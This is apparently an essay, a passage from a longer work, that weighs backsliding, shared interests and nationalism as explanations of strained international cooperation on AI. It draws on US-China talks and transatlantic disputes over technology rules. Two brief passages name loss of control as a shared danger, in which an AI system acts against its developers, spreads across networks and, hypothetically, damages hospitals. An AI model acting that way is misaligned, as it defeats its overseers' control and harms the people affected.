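Geography may explain much of democracies' good record of honoring alliances. Nieman and Gibler (2023) point out in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* that democracies cluster in regions, especially Western Europe, that settled their worst territorial conflicts and then had a long peace. Allies there seldom have to fight for one another, so they have few chances to break their commitments. Autocracies are more often in regions with unresolved disputes, where allies do call for help.

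A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead. Suppose democracies and autocracies both break half of the promises that come due, but only 10% of democracies' promises come due, compared with 40% of autocracies'. Democracies would then break 5% of all their promises and autocracies 20%. Democracies would look four times as reliable, even though both are equally likely to break a promise that comes due.

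Nieman and Gibler found that democracies were no more reliable allies than other states once they accounted for how dangerous each state's surroundings were. Whatever their institutions, allies were more likely to abandon a commitment in riskier settings. They cite France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies. Their objection is weaker against Leeds, who looked only at promises that had come due, but some of those promises may have been much harder to keep than others.

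They also suggest that peace may help to produce democracy. A state with threatening neighbours tends to build up its army and concentrate power, while a safe one can spread power more widely. An outside threat could therefore lead to both backsliding and failed cooperation, without either causing the other. For example, a government that feels threatened by a rival's AI programme might override its legislature and also stop sharing research with allies.

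Promises about AI may be tested more often than promises to fight. A defence pact can go untested for decades, but a promise to delay dangerous models is tested whenever a company has a profitable one ready. Western governments made most of their AI commitments after 2023, and they have not yet had to give up anything valuable to keep many of them.

### Autocracies that cooperate

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez asked in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014) why some dictatorships cooperate more than others. They examined three qualities that scholars often credit for democracies' success at cooperating: leaders answer to someone, they cannot change policy at will, and outsiders can see what they are doing. Autocracies have these qualities to different degrees. In a single-party regime, senior party figures can sometimes restrain or replace the leader, and the party's procedures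 outlast any one person. In a personalist regime, the leader controls policy and appointments, and close associates owe their positions to the leader. Military regimes are harder to classify, since a junta may restrain its leader or may be too divided to make policy at all.

Mattes and Rodríguez found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones. This supports the realist case by showing that a state can be a useful partner without free elections. But it also weakens that case, because the differences among autocracies come from institutional constraints, much the same ones that Hyde and Saunders emphasise. For a backsliding democracy, the important question would be how far power has passed to one person. A country could lose points on a democracy index for restricting the press, yet keep a cabinet, party and civil service that hold the leader to agreements.

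An unconstrained leader can make deals quickly, which may be especially useful in AI. An American treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority of senators can delay it for years. A president who avoids the Senate can complete an agreement much faster. If AI keeps advancing as fast as it did in 2026, an agreement that takes four years to ratify might cover models that nobody uses any more.

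The usual reply is that a leader can undo such a deal as quickly as he made it. Ratification is slow partly because it builds support for an agreement. Legislators who voted for the agreement have a reason to protect it, and agencies and companies that have adapted to it will resist another change. A deal between two leaders has few such defenders. Realists can rightly answer that a deal doesn't need defenders if both sides still gain from it, but this helps only where the gains are steady, and in AI they may change with each new generation of models.

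### What rivals could both fear from AI

Some AI dangers would harm rival countries alike. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Such a system could spread across borders through computer networks. Another is misuse by a third party, such as a terrorist group that uses a model to make a pathogen. A third is accidental war, which could start if one side's automated system misclassifies a military exercise as an attack. In each case, a government has a selfish reason to want its rival's AI to be safe, and might share a testing method or a warning without getting anything in return.

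A simple model of repeated dealings shows how fear could sustain an agreement without any help from courts or voters. Two states each decide every year whether to comply. Let R be the yearly value to a state when both comply, T its value in a year when it cheats and the other complies, and P its yearly value after the agreement has collapsed. Suppose that a cheater is always caught within a year and that the other side then leaves for good. If a leader values next year at δ times as much as this year, complying is at least as good as cheating when

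δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Illustrative situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both sides come to fear an uncontrolled race | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.25 |
| A year of cheating could win a large lead | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The second and third rows differ in how patient a leader must be to comply, for reasons unrelated to regime type. In the second, fear makes the collapse of the agreement worse for a leader, so even a fairly impatient one will comply. In the third, the gain from getting ahead is so large that only a patient leader will comply.

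Domestic politics can still affect δ, the weight a leader gives to the future. A president who expects to leave office in two years may care less about what follows than a dictator who expects to rule for twenty, though a dictator who fears a coup next month may also care little. There is no obvious reason why democracies as a group should be more patient. The model also assumes that partners discover cheating within a year. Where that is doubtful, a free press and independent auditors become valuable again as sources of information.

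A government can also fear its rival's AI more than it fears AI in general. Most governments seem to have both fears, and fear of a rival's AI gives them a reason to race even though fear of AI in general gives them a reason to cooperate.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement didn't require either leader to give up weapons or admit inspectors, but it addressed a danger that both had good reason to take seriously.

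Trump and Xi took up the subject again in 2026, over three meetings. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the first, in Beijing in May, with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. But Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the leaders had discussed guardrails and signed nothing.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and Xinhua both announced the agreement, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said a round of talks was due in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel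 or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go further than a hotline because it touches on the work of AISI and CAISI.

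Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but his wording was loose. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers once to "any military decisions" and once only to major military operations. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might be satisfied if a general approved the campaign. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is broader than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but vaguer, and an outsider would struggle to check compliance with either.

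These agreements are good evidence that democracy is not a precondition for cooperation on AI. V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy, yet the United States reached an understanding with it in Lima in 2024, before the American V-Dem score fell steeply, and reached several more afterwards. Shared dangers can explain both the Lima statement and the later understandings. An unconstrained president's liking for personal deals could also explain the later ones, but not the Lima statement.

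The agreements provide much less evidence about closer cooperation. A hotline is useful even between enemies, since either side can ignore a message it doesn't believe. Nothing the two countries have announced requires them to show each other an unreleased model or rely on the other's test results. A partner's institutions should matter most in those kinds of cooperation, which Washington has not tried with Beijing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

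### What to expect if interests decide

If shared interests matter more than regime type, governments should cooperate more on AI as they become more afraid of it, especially after an incident that frightens several of them at once. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals in America, Europe and China, all three should cooperate more, even if their democracy scores did not change. An attack that one government blamed on another should make those two cooperate less.

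Relative capability should matter too. A state with a comfortable lead has little reason to accept limits, while a state that is behind wants the leader to slow down. The two presidents' positions fit this pattern. In September, Xi urged safeguards at the White House and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported much the same division in Shenzhen. If Chinese developers caught up, Washington should become keener on mutual limits and Beijing less so.

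If this view is right, the United States should cooperate most with allies that have something it needs. Britain might offer AISI's skilled testers, and the Netherlands the machines that print the most advanced chips. If CAISI became as good at testing as AISI, American interest in the partnership should decline, however healthy both democracies were.

Predictions like these are useful only if someone measures fear and capability beforehand. Otherwise, a realist can look at any agreement and conclude that the parties must have shared an interest. Model evaluations roughly measure capability, and budgets and published threat assessments give some idea of what a government fears.

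Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but a clearer test of the realist view will come in 2027, after the new Congress sits. If Congress reasserts itself while the dangers of AI and the balance of capability stay about the same, realists should expect London and Brussels to trust American promises on AI no more than they do now.

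## The case that nationalism and disputes over regulation explain the rift

On a third view of the transatlantic rift over AI, the two sides can quarrel without either becoming less democratic. American voters elected a government that dislikes foreign rules for American technology companies, and European voters elected governments that favour such rules. Britain also left the European Union by democratic means. Voters chose to leave in 2016, the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to begin the process, and Parliament gave it. When Boris Johnson suspended Parliament in 2019, the same court declared the suspension void. The EU lost a large member even though the checks on British ministers had held.

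Such rejections are common. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, observed that popular opposition had delayed or prevented new international institutions and led countries to leave existing ones. They also pointed to popular movements for more cooperation, such as the campaign to keep Britain in the EU.

A nationalist government can also rewrite an agreement and stay in it. During Trump's first term, the United States renegotiated NAFTA, its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. *Populism as a ‘corrective’ to trade agreements?* (Heldt and Csehi, 2021) traces populist ideas in the new agreement. Democrats in the House of Representatives demanded tougher enforcement of labour rules before they would vote for it. Both chambers then approved it by large majorities, which gave an "America First" agreement more support in Congress than many internationalist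 presidents have won for theirs, and Joe Biden kept it.

### Why nationalism competes with the argument about weak institutions

Copelovitch and Pevehouse (2019) argued in *International Organizations in a New Era of Populist Nationalism* that scholars should treat populism and nationalism separately, because each may affect international cooperation differently. Populists object to rule by elites, while nationalists object to rule by foreigners. An American populist might therefore dismiss a report on a dangerous model because government experts wrote it, even if they were American. An American nationalist might trust a report from CAISI, the US body, but dismiss one from AISI, its British counterpart.

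Populists do not always oppose international rules, either. In *Populism's Antagonism to International Law*, Prieto Rudolphy (2022) criticised legal scholars for often assuming that they do, and found a more complicated history in Latin America.

Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks (2018) argued that the radical left attacks international governance for its limits, whereas nationalists reject it in principle. If so, negotiators could win over a government that finds an AI treaty too strict by loosening its terms, but this would do little to persuade a government that wants no foreign authority over its companies.

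The best statistical evidence comes from trade. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2022), in *Nationalism, Populism, and Trade Agreements*, examined which states joined preferential trade agreements, whose members give one another better terms than they give outsiders. Democracies with nationalist or populist governments were especially reluctant to join. In non-democracies, neither nationalism nor populism made a systematic difference. *Nationalism, Regime Type, and Trade Agreements* (2025), by Mansfield and colleagues, confirmed the strong negative relationship between nationalism and signing trade agreements in democracies. Their explanation is that nationalist voters tend to dislike trade, and a democratic government that ignores its voters may lose office.

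In the trade research, cooperation suffers because leaders have to answer to voters. This is nearly the reverse of the argument that backsliding makes states worse partners, in which cooperation suffers because leaders no longer have to answer to anyone. A nationalist government that had rigged its elections could sign agreements its voters hated without being voted out, so backsliding might even weaken the effect of nationalism on policy.

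But these studies measure whether states join new agreements, not whether they keep old ones. They also concern trade, on which many voters have firm opinions because an agreement can lead a local factory to close. Voters pay much less attention to AI testing, so a nationalist leader has more freedom there, and public opinion explains less of what the leader does.

Nationalism doesn't always raise trade barriers. *Are nationalist countries more protectionist* (2025) modelled countries whose consumers are nationalist to different degrees. More nationalism lowered the tariff that a sufficiently impatient country could sustain in cooperation with a partner, but raised it for a patient country. Data on 18 countries that use antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices, supported the model. However, the model deals with consumers, and the present rift is mostly about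 governments.

A government may carry out its voters' wishes and weaken democracy at the same time. Cole and Schofer (2022), who studied populist rule between 1990 and 2017, considered whether it can both revive and threaten democracy. A populist might bring ignored voters back to the polls and then use their support to attack the courts. So even if Trump's AI policy is popular, backsliding may have contributed to it.

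### The American case against European and British rules

JD Vance, the American vice-president, set out the administration's position at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He objected to two EU laws in particular. One was the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to act against illegal content and the largest of them to reduce wider risks. Vance accused it of policing what adults may read. The other was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whose costs he said had led some small companies to block European users.

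Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also said the country wanted to work with everyone present, under international rules that helped the industry grow. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not.

In July 2025 the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world and turning the country's lead into "an enduring global alliance". R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* explained that federal agencies were to argue for the American approach to AI governance in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies and to counter Chinese influence there. The plan was nationalist but hardly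 isolationist. Washington wanted allies to buy American technology and oppose China without regulating American companies.

Three days after the Paris speech, Vance gave a much harsher one at the Munich Security Conference. The text is in a volume edited by the conference's own Franke (2025), *Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions*. Vance said that the threat to Europe that worried him most was neither Russia nor China but Europe's retreat from values it shared with the United States. He gave several examples:

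- Romania's constitutional court had annulled a presidential election in December 2024 over alleged Russian interference.
- German police had raided the homes of people suspected of posting misogynistic comments.
- A British court had convicted Adam Smith-Connor, an army veteran who prayed silently near an abortion clinic, in what Vance called a "backslide" from the rights of conscience.
- The conference organisers had excluded lawmakers from populist parties on the left and right.

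He acknowledged that some of the loudest calls for censorship had come from his own country, and accused the Biden administration of bullying social media companies. He said the Trump administration would defend people's right to speak even when it disagreed with them.

The argument became official strategy that December. The administration wrote that Europe had to change course to remain a reliable ally and that America should help it do so, according to Reuters' *US strategy document says Europe risks ‘civilisational erasure’* (2025). The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists censorship and the suppression of political opposition among Europe's problems and promises to oppose "elite-driven" restrictions on liberty there. It also promises not to impose democracy on countries with very different traditions, such as the Gulf monarchies. Anticipating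 the charge of hypocrisy, the administration wrote that it could fairly expect more of its friends.

The US government has made similar complaints about Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to remove illegal material and protect children from harmful content. In August 2025 the State Department reported serious restrictions on free expression in Britain and objected that the act covered even American companies with no offices there. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

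On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act as an EU commissioner, and four leaders of British and German groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to coerce American platforms into punishing opinions they disliked.

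If the administration is right, democracy is declining in Europe and Britain, and the United States is reacting to that decline. Its case resembles the argument that backsliding makes states worse partners, but with Europe and Britain as the backsliding states instead of the United States.

### The European and British replies

Boris Pistorius, then Germany's defence minister, shouted "That is unacceptable" during Vance's speech in Munich and rewrote his own before delivering it two hours later. In the text Franke published, Pistorius points out that the far-right Alternative for Germany was campaigning like any other party, that one of its leading candidates had been on prime-time television the night before, and that outlets that spread Russian propaganda could question ministers at government press conferences. He adds that a democracy must be able to defend itself against extremists who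 want to destroy it.

The Scottish government denied Vance's claim that it had warned people against praying in their own homes. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told Vance at the White House that Britain had enjoyed free speech for a very long time and would keep it.

Breton compared the visa bans to Joseph McCarthy's pursuit of suspected communists in the 1950s. He noted that 90% of the European Parliament and all 27 member states had voted for the Digital Services Act. The European Commission condemned the bans and defended its right to regulate its own market. Britain's government said every country could set its own visa rules, but that it supported the institutions trying to keep the most harmful content off the internet.

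Breton's point about the vote is good because it applies the administration's own standard. If an elected American government may refuse international rules, elected European governments may set rules for companies that do business in Europe. The administration has a better argument where European rules affect what Americans can read, which could happen if a platform applies one policy everywhere to save money. But the Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against Elon Musk's platform X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and blocking researchers' access to data, not for leaving posts up.

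Vance's criticisms have some support from people with no sympathy for Trump. V-Dem's experts judged that free expression had declined in Britain, and they scored Romania well below the United States. Courts that cancel elections deserve scrutiny, even when the interference is real. But Vance said much less about whether legislatures and courts can restrain a leader, the area where V-Dem's experts saw the sharpest American decline. Both sides' criticisms can therefore be partly right.

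### Rules moved closer while trust fell

The dispute over technology rules is much older than Trump's second term. Barack Obama complained in 2015 that some European action against American technology companies was meant to protect European competitors. In 2021 the Biden administration announced tariffs on six countries, including Britain, Italy and Spain, over their taxes on digital services, but suspended them at once to allow negotiations. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, wrote that the Trump administration's hostility to the EU and closeness to technology executives had intensified these long-standing tensions.

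Relations did not improve when the rules moved closer together, which suggests that the rules themselves were not the main cause of the rift. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, found that the two sides were gradually converging on subjects from AI governance to children's safety online even as they trusted each other less. Meta had reached a settlement in California over young people's use of social media that resembled the Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok, and competition authorities on both sides had won cases over Google's app store. The EU had also moved towards the American position on AI. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) described a Commission package that would delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until late 2027 and let companies train AI on more kinds of personal data without asking for consent.

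Scott argues that the dispute over Greenland was a turning point for European officials. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain, that opposed his plan to acquire the island from Denmark, a NATO ally. He dropped the threat within days. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had told his ministers that the consequences of violating an ally's sovereignty would be "unprecedented".

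Scott drew on two workshops he ran for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, a think-tank in Washington. The lab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that one participant saw a "material shift" in how European governments viewed the United States after the Greenland dispute, and that participants considered it more consequential than a decade of friction over digital rules. Each workshop had only 14 to 18 participants, all speaking anonymously, so the discussions are better evidence of how some well-placed officials and specialists explain the rift than of what caused it.

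Participants did identify one concrete harm, to negotiations on an agreement that would let American and European police obtain electronic evidence from companies across the Atlantic. They said the talks were well advanced before Trump returned to office and had since frozen for political reasons, even though, as Scott notes, both sides badly need a deal. Similarly, AISI and CAISI might agree on every technical question about a joint AI testing project and still fail to get it approved because their governments were in a dispute over an island.

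Europeans have their own reasons to pull away from the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, was promoting "digital sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology, before the Greenland dispute. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a package to build more chips, cloud services and AI infrastructure in Europe. France wants to go furthest, while Poland and other eastern members are more cautious because they rely on American protection. DFRLab reports that participants saw three aims mixed in the package: protection from coercion, a stronger European industry and a political response to lost trust. A European government seeking a stronger industry would have wanted much the same policy under any American president.

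### How to tell these causes from backsliding

When a government takes a step that damages cooperation, nationalism or an ordinary dispute over regulation is the more likely cause if three conditions hold: the government announced the step to voters beforehand and carried it out lawfully, a government facing strong checks would have done the same, and the policy has lasted. Weak constraints become a more plausible explanation if a leader acts without warning or clear authority and then changes course.

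| American step | Announced and lawful? | Likely under stronger checks? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's executive order on AI | Yes, the 2024 Republican platform promised it | Yes, a president can revoke such an order alone | Yes |
| Opposing European digital rules | Mostly | Yes, Obama and Biden also objected, though less fiercely | Yes, for more than a decade |
| Threatening allies with tariffs over Greenland | Not in the platform, and legally doubtful | Probably not | The threat lasted days, the demand much longer |

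The Greenland dispute is the hardest part of the rift to explain by a single cause. Harry Truman's administration offered Denmark $100 million for the island in 1946, so the wish to own it does not come from backsliding. Denmark refused, and the two countries later became founding members of NATO. In 2026, however, President Trump tried to force Denmark to sell by threatening tariffs that Congress had not approved. A month later the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his earlier tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Nationalism explains the aim fairly well, but weak constraints on the executive help to explain how Trump pursued it, which did much of the damage to trust.

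The visa bans are also mixed evidence. Rubio had announced in May 2025 that he would deny visas to foreigners who censored Americans, and immigration law gives the secretary of state broad power to exclude people. Courts could still intervene, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Imran Ahmed, a British campaigner targeted by the bans who lived legally in the United States. But few earlier administrations would probably have punished a former EU commissioner for a law that Europe's elected representatives had passed.

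Backsliding leaders often act lawfully, so the legality of a step is weaker evidence against backsliding than it first appears. Viktor Orbán's party, for example, had the two-thirds majority it needed to write a new constitution for Hungary. Observers therefore also have to ask whether a lawful step weakens the bodies that could check later steps.

In 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president more power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American companies' promises to protect Europeans' personal data. The decision came from an independent court and will probably outlast Trump, so it would pass an ordinary test of democratic procedure. Yet DFRLab reports that workshop participants saw it as a threat to the agreement under which companies send that data across the Atlantic. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators,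 noted that the EU had relied explicitly on the FTC's independence when it approved the transfers, and asked the European Commission to assess whether the arrangement still worked. That concern can be explained without nationalism or a dislike of European rules. An AI agreement that relied on an independent American agency to hold developers to their promises would raise the same concern.

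## What large studies find about regime change and international commitments

If backsliding itself makes states worse partners, a country that becomes less democratic should join fewer international agreements, leave more of them or comply with them less, even if its military strength, allies and voters' opinions stay the same. With those unchanged, realists would expect little to change, and scholars who blame nationalism would expect trouble only if the new government were also nationalist. AI agreements are too few and too recent to test these predictions, but political scientists have two centuries of data on how states behave in international organizations (IOs), the permanent bodies that states set up by agreement.

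### Joining organizations

Fairley and colleagues counted how many formal international organizations (IOs) each state belonged to in every year from 1816 to 2023. The average was 68 per state. Democracies belonged to more IOs than autocracies throughout the period. That alone is weak evidence that democracy leads states to join IOs, because democracies also tend to be richer, which could explain the difference, and because democracy and IOs both spread after 1945 and could have done so independently.

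To get closer to the effect of democracy itself, they used fixed effects, which are terms in a statistical model that absorb differences nobody has measured directly. A country fixed effect absorbs whatever is permanent about a country, so the model compares Spain with Spain in other years, not with Norway. A region-year fixed effect absorbs whatever happened across a whole region in a given year, such as the founding of a development bank that every neighbour joined. Their strictest model was, in simplified form,

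M = β × D + controls + country effect + region-year effect + error

M is the number of international organizations a state belongs to. D is the state's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index a year earlier, in units of 0.1. The controls are economic output, output per person, military disputes and whether the state was a major power. The main estimate is β, the number of additional memberships associated with a 0.1 rise in the democracy score.

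Imagine a country whose score rises by 0.3 in a decade while its memberships grow from 50 to 65. If similar neighbours with unchanged scores went from 50 to 62, the model would attribute three of the new memberships to democracy, or one for each 0.1. The estimate shrinks a great deal as the comparison becomes stricter:

| What the model takes into account | Extra memberships per 0.1 rise in democracy |
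|---|---|
| Nothing else | 6.2 |
| The controls | 3.4 |
| The controls and permanent differences between countries | 2.7 |
| The same, plus worldwide trends | 1.0 |
| The same, but with regional trends in place of worldwide ones | 0.96 |

Most of the raw association comes from other factors, such as differences in economic size and wealth and trends that affected many countries at once. After accounting for these, about one extra membership remains, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to 1.4. For a state that belongs to 68 international organizations, that is about 1.5% more.

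Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006), found what looks like a larger effect. In their data from 1965 to 2000, a change from autocracy to democracy raised a state's predicted memberships by 20%. In the newer model, a country that climbed from 0.2 to 0.8 on V-Dem's index would gain about six memberships, or 9% of the 2023 average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the studies measured democracy differently and states belonged to fewer IOs in the earlier period. The different periods probably explain part of the gap.

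When Fairley and colleagues repeated their analysis for every 11-year stretch since 1816, they found a strong link between democracy and IO membership in only two periods, just after the Second World War and from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. Mansfield and Pevehouse's data include all of the second period. Before 1945, democracy and membership were mostly unrelated, and in the 1870s the states that became more democratic belonged to fewer IOs. Since 2000, the link has generally been absent again. Leaving out the two strong periods reduces the overall estimate from 0.96 to 0.62.

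Democracy was spreading both after 1945 and from the 1970s. In the first period, countries that were becoming more democratic helped to found new international organizations (IOs), and in the second they mainly joined existing ones. Mansfield and Pevehouse argue that membership helps a new democracy's leaders make their promises of reform credible. People at home and abroad have reason to doubt these promises, because leaders in a transition are often tempted to reverse reforms. Joining an IO that expects its members to be democratic gives leaders more to lose if they do so.

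An old democracy that is backsliding has no such motive, so these results may not hold in reverse. In the model, a 0.1 fall in democracy removes as many memberships as a 0.1 rise adds. But a government that weakens its courts doesn't give up its memberships by doing so, and Fairley and colleagues found no clear pattern when they looked at withdrawals separately. They also used V-Dem's electoral index, which leaves out legislative and judicial limits on the executive, so their study would not capture Congress's loss of power over the president, the largest part of the American decline.

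The timing is a problem for the argument that backsliding makes states worse partners. If elections and executive constraints make promises credible, they should have done so in 1900 and 2010 as well as in 1985. The timing fits the realist view better, since it suggests that circumstances determine when democracy matters. Autocracies also caught up by joining international organizations and founding their own.

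But a count of memberships would miss a state leaving an international organization of democracies and joining one of autocracies, because its total would stay the same. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) examined which states belonged to the same organizations between 1925 and 2010, and found that democracies and autocracies increasingly sorted themselves into separate ones. This held after they accounted for trade, distance and geopolitical alignment.

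Regime type seems to matter less in organizations with a narrow job. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members affected how states designed general-purpose international organizations, but not task-specific ones. A network of institutes that test AI models has a narrow job, so its members' politics should matter less than they would in a body with authority over AI's effects on elections, policing and speech, which would be closer to the general-purpose kind.

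### Leaving them

The most thorough work on withdrawal is *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025). They searched a century of news reports and archives for every case in which a state left an international organization or was suspended from one, across 198 states and 534 organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, they count 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no upward trend. States carried out fewer than 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that left later returned. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

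Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain withdrawal as a form of hard bargaining. A government that dislikes an IO's policies normally tries to change them from inside, by voting, lobbying or holding back money. If this fails, it may threaten to go. Three things make that more likely:

- The government is dissatisfied with the organization.
- Its preferences have moved away from those of the other members.
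- Its power is declining, so it would have less leverage if it waited.

In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to pull the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. He obtained lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat before the waiting period for leaving ended.

According to Fairley and colleagues, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no correlation between a state's level of democracy and its withdrawals. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal either. Nationalist governments are common and withdrawals are rare, so most nationalist governments do not withdraw. This considerably weakens the view that nationalism explains broken cooperation, although the trade research still suggests that nationalist democracies are slower to sign new agreements.

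These results support the realists most, since they emphasise causes such as diverging preferences and declining power. But backsliding can itself make preferences diverge. A government that begins to harass journalists will soon disagree with other democracies about whether outsiders should monitor press freedom. If it then leaves the monitoring body, a study might correctly attribute the exit to diverging preferences, even though backsliding caused the divergence. Nationalism could also lead to withdrawal indirectly, by changing a government's preferences.

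Withdrawals are also so rare that a study could easily miss a moderate effect. About 190 states hold roughly 13,000 IO memberships, and there are only three or four withdrawals a year. At that rate, a typical state would leave an IO about once every 54 years. If backsliding doubled the risk, that state would leave one every 27 years, which is longer than most episodes of backsliding last. The lack of a correlation is good evidence that backsliding governments do not leave IOs in large numbers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

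The data end in 2022, before the most unusual case. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, a list that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. They play down its scale, even though they were writing for the United Nations University, which was on the list. The United States belongs to about 90 formal international organizations, and only a handful of them were listed, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc. Most of the other non-UN entries were forums, funds and coalitions. The United States kept its seats at the UN and the World Bank, where it has the most influence. Still, the two scholars allowed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that future exits might not follow the historical pattern.

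Withdrawing from an international organization (IO) harms the country that leaves, even when the withdrawal has nothing to do with backsliding. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), a chapter of their book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas show that other states become less likely to sign later treaties with a country that has left an IO. Investors also rate that country as riskier, although the material losses tend to be small. Britain or the EU might therefore trust American promises on AI less after the United States left the World Health Organization, even if Congress and the courts had not weakened.

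### Voting inside them

A government can also stay in an organization and obstruct it. *Beyond Exit* (2024) distinguishes four ways populist governments disengage from international institutions and notes that only a few have withdrawn. The United States has remained in the World Trade Organization while blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body, and a count of memberships would not show this obstruction.

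Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025), in *The Backsliding Bloc?*, tested whether backsliders were more likely than other democracies to vote the way most autocracies did on each resolution of the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states. They used 22,911 votes on 488 resolutions from 2006 to 2023 and treated an abstention as a refusal of support. They counted a country as a backslider if it began as a democracy and then lost at least 0.1 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which includes checks on the executive. They controlled for each country's wealth, its level of democracy and how often it agreed with the United States in the UN General Assembly, and for the share of a resolution's sponsors that were democracies.

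Backsliders voted much like other democracies on resolutions that state a general principle, such as a right to clean water, but were more likely to side with the autocracies on resolutions that criticise a named country. The difference was sharpest on contentious resolutions of the second kind, where Meyerrose and Nooruddin could not distinguish backsliders from autocracies. A resolution counted as contentious if most autocracies voted against at least three of four Western countries that helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Australia, Britain, France and the United States).

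They then checked the General Assembly, which has many more members and subjects:

| Votes in the UN General Assembly | Backsliders compared with other democracies |
|---|---|
| All recorded votes, 1946–2023 | Less likely to side with autocracies |
| Contentious votes, 1946–2023 | Less likely |
| Votes the United States called important, 1983–2022 | No clear difference |
| Votes both important to the United States and contentious | More likely, especially since 2013 |

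Meyerrose and Nooruddin call this selective contestation. Backsliding governments still hold elections and want other countries to regard them as democratic, and many benefit from Western-backed trade and finance. They therefore have little reason to oppose the whole system, but they do want to weaken any body that might publicly criticise their conduct at home, because the opposition could use the criticism against them. In 2022, for instance, Argentina, Brazil and India abstained on a Western-backed text about China's treatment of people in Xinjiang, and Bolivia, Indonesia and Senegal helped vote it down.

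This study is the best statistical support for the argument that backsliding makes states worse partners, but it supports only part of that argument. Backsliders appear to resist outside scrutiny, which is different from breaking promises in general. Tracking each country before and after it began to backslide was impractical because many members sat on the council for only a few years, so the study compares countries with one another. Some backsliders may have disliked resolutions against named countries before they began to backslide.

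### Does the direction of change matter, or only the level?

If a country's score falls from 0.75 to 0.57, its partners might expect it to behave like any other country with a score of 0.57. Or they might expect it to behave worse, because a government that is dismantling checks on its power has more to hide than one that has had weak checks for decades.

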